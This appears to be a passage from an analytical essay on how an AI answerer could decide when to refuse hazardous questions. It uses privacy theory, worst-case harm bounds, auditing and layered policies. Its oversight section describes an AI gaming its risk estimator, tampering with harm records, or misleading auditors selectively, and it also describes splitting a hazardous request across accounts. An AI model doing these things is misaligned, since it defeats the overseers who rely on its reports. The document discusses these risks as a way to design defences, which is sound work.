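Differential privacy uses a similar inequality but leaves out the attacker's beliefs. Kifer and Machanavajjhala argue that assumptions about the attacker are "absolutely necessary", because a guarantee without them would allow almost nothing to be released. A guarantee with explicit assumptions fails if they omit a realistic attacker, but others can see and criticise the omission. Designers of a context-relative standard could likewise publish its reference recipients.

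Pufferfish blocks the jeweller from learning a protected secret just as it blocks the thief, and it doesn't measure harm. Anyone using it to answer questions would therefore need a different list of secrets for each kind of recipient.

### When a refusal gives the answer away

The Pufferfish condition covers every possible output, including a refusal. Suppose a specialist has 100 possible methods for solving a laboratory problem, only one of which works, and asks about each in turn. If the answerer truthfully says "that won't work" 99 times and refuses once, the refusal identifies the one that works.

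The answerer could hide the method that works by also refusing some of the other questions at random. If it refuses 20% of the questions about methods that fail, the specialist gets about 21 refusals, each with roughly a 5% chance of being about the method that works. But the answerer has still ruled out nearly 80 methods. To reveal nothing, it would have to decide from the question alone, without considering whether the method works, and refuse all 100. That would deny honest researchers 99 harmless answers.

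If a refusal would reveal as much as an answer, the answer adds no harm and the formula permits it. That result is correct for the single reply, but starting to answer the series of questions was a mistake. A standard therefore has to compare whole policies for answering and refusing, chosen before anyone asks, as well as single replies.

Refusals that depend on the recipient are harder to interpret, because a user who is refused may not know whether the reason was the subject or something about himself. This uncertainty gives only partial protection, since two people with different credentials can compare their results.

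### Answers that add up and travel

A reply that leaks nothing by itself can reveal the secret when the question is repeated. Bai, He and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, with a construction that also works for the safe. Suppose the designer wants to hide only whether the combination is odd or even. The answerer gives an odd number followed by an even one, where one is the real combination and the other is a random decoy. A single reply gives no clue which is real, so by the Pufferfish measure it leaks nothing. But someone who asks twice will see the real number both times and almost certainly two different decoys, which shows them which number is real.

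Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish limits add up predictably over many replies only if the system also satisfies inequalities like those of differential privacy. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for ordinary questions and answers, so an answerer has to record what it has told each person and judge each new answer together with the old ones. The record also makes misuse easier to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their AI Snake Oil essay that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than a single query, because it provides much more evidence.

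If three partners split a hazardous request into one question each, all three of their records will look innocent. If the answerer treated all its users as one person, it would refuse almost everything, because some user will already have learned the other parts. It seems more sensible to combine everyone's records only for the few most severe harms, and otherwise to link accounts when their questions fit together suspiciously well.

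Forecasting who else will learn an answer is even harder. Bisdikian, Cerutti and colleagues (2013), in *Reasoning about the Impacts of Information Sharing*, model a sender whose recipients may forward a message. The sender has to estimate how likely each person is to pass the message on, how much of it they will pass on, what each reader can infer from it, and how much good or harm those inferences will do. For example, if the first recipient gets 70% of the content and passes on half of that, the second gets 35%.

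The simple version assumes that people who pass a message on add nothing to it and that the sender knows who is in contact with whom. But a recipient with an AI model could fill in the missing parts before passing the message on, and an answerer serving the public would know little about its users' contacts. So for most questions, the answerer would have to use an average rate of spread for that type of answer.

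### A cautious estimate of harm

The standard has to specify what to do when the answerer's estimates are uncertain, as they often will be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to cap the probability of harm in a given context when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They would check each action just before an AI takes it, because testing every possible situation in advance is impossible.

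One method keeps a set of theories and updates the probability of each as evidence arrives. It discards a theory only if its probability is less than a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all the likelier ones. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

Suppose the answerer has three theories about the anonymous caller, and considers how likely a theft is if it tells him the combination.

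| Theory | Current probability | Chance of theft if told |
|---|---|---|
| He is the jeweller | 90% | 0% |
| He is an amateur thief | 9% | 50% |
| He is a professional thief | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of a theft is 5.4%. With α at 5%, the method discards the third theory and gives a limit of 50%, but lowering α to 0.4% keeps all three theories and raises the limit to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory stays in the set at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the theory's starting probability. If that probability is 10% and the designer wants to be 95% sure, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%. The designer would have to use the 90% figure, nearly 17 times the average.

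An experiment by the same researchers shows that such caution can reduce rewards. A program repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards, in a game that ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. When α was close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the program earned little. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the safeguard performed about as well as using the average probability of harm.

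The experiment also shows why a limit on each answer isn't enough. One version of the safeguard was given the true probabilities and rejected any action with more than a 10% chance of causing an explosion. The program still died often, because a game could last 25 turns, and a 10% risk on every turn adds up to a 93% risk over that many turns.

The method limits the total probability of harm, whereas the formula concerns only the harm an answer adds. A theft by a professional who would have drilled successfully anyway still counts in full, unless the designer defines harm as a theft that would not otherwise have happened. With that change, the cautious estimate seems a reasonable default for irreparable harms. For a loss that insurance would cover, the average is better, because constant over-caution would do honest people more harm than it prevented.

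### Who checks the answerer's estimates?

The superintelligent AI answering a question may be the only one able to estimate the harm from a new scientific discovery. People would then rely on it to say which of its own answers are safe. Bengio and colleagues list a version of this as an open problem. They ask how to ensure that an AI proposing actions has not learned to exploit loopholes in the system that estimates the risk of those actions.

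Past results provide little evidence about rare disasters. Suppose the answerer gives 10,000 answers and says that each has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster. Even if the true chance were ten times as high, there would be about a 90% chance of no disaster. An auditor could learn more by testing predictions about common events, such as whether beginners given a certain answer can complete a harmless laboratory task. Accurate predictions about these events would be encouraging, but an answerer that wanted to mislead people could be accurate about everything except the cases that mattered.

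Records of harm can also be wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that as long as the recording system works, "harm happened" and "somebody recorded harm" predict the same data. An AI could therefore learn to keep recorded harm low rather than actual harm. They suggest the AI might avoid this if one of the theories it takes seriously counts tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

Human reviewers need checking too, since they may approve whatever a more intelligent system tells them. An auditor could plant false estimates among the real ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* did this with three of the 12 probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert. A second AI could also make its own estimates, ideally without seeing the first one's reasoning. Two systems with similar training may share blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

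Outsiders can check an estimate against the limit only if they know the limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

### Can people predict the decision?

The assistant in the example got a different decision after the jeweller hired a guard, and might have got another after asking about the guard's nights off. These changes would look arbitrary to the assistant, who may know nothing about the calculation. A scientist planning a two-year project has a more serious problem if the answerer might stop helping halfway through.

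Companies already change their rules in ways that are hard to follow. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, quotes a threshold that once covered any model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" this way, so one that could be but hasn't been no longer qualifies. In its announcement, the company said it had sharpened its definitions but did not describe this kind of change.

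A company could publish the list of harms, the baseline year, the reference recipients and the limits, and announce every revision. It could also publish worked cases, as courts do, so that people could reason from them. When a request is refused, the answerer can usually explain what the user would have to prove, but not always what makes the answer dangerous. "Prove that you own the safe" helps an honest user and gives a thief almost nothing, while "we refused because this method works" would confirm the method to both.

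### A fixed core, tiers and judgment

These objections are strongest against a standard that leaves every decision to the answerer's own calculation. A layered standard would rely less on that calculation.

The first layer would be a short list of answers nobody gets, such as practical help with weapons that could kill very large numbers of people. The answerer could not override this list, however sure it was that the recipient was honest. The second layer would sort other sensitive subjects into tiers by how much an answer helps a few reference recipients, who should include both a novice and a specialist who lacks one thing. Each tier would have a default and a credential that relaxes it. In the third layer, the answerer would apply the formula to the individual case. It could be stricter than the tier whenever it saw a reason, but more lenient only up to a fixed limit on the added harm.

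This arrangement partly answers each objection. People would know the core and the tiers in advance, and an error in the answerer's estimates could not release anything in the core. A persuasive liar would also have less to gain, because no story would get them the most dangerous answers.

The layers protect people best when their failures are independent. Suppose the core misses one in 100 of the most dangerous questions and the answerer's judgment independently misses one in 1,000. Only one in 100,000 of those questions would get past both. But the core and the tiers give no protection against a discovery that nobody has listed, so protection then depends entirely on the answerer's judgment. An answerer whose judgment is poor enough to miss the danger would also be unlikely to ask for help.

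A company could require a delay and a human review before the answerer releases any discovery far from existing knowledge, though the reviewers might not understand the discovery and patients might be waiting for it. The company could also reduce the problem by moving each discovery into the core or a tier once people had studied it. The list would grow as the answerer made more discoveries, and someone would have to remove entries as defences improved, or the core would slowly fill with answers that were no longer dangerous.
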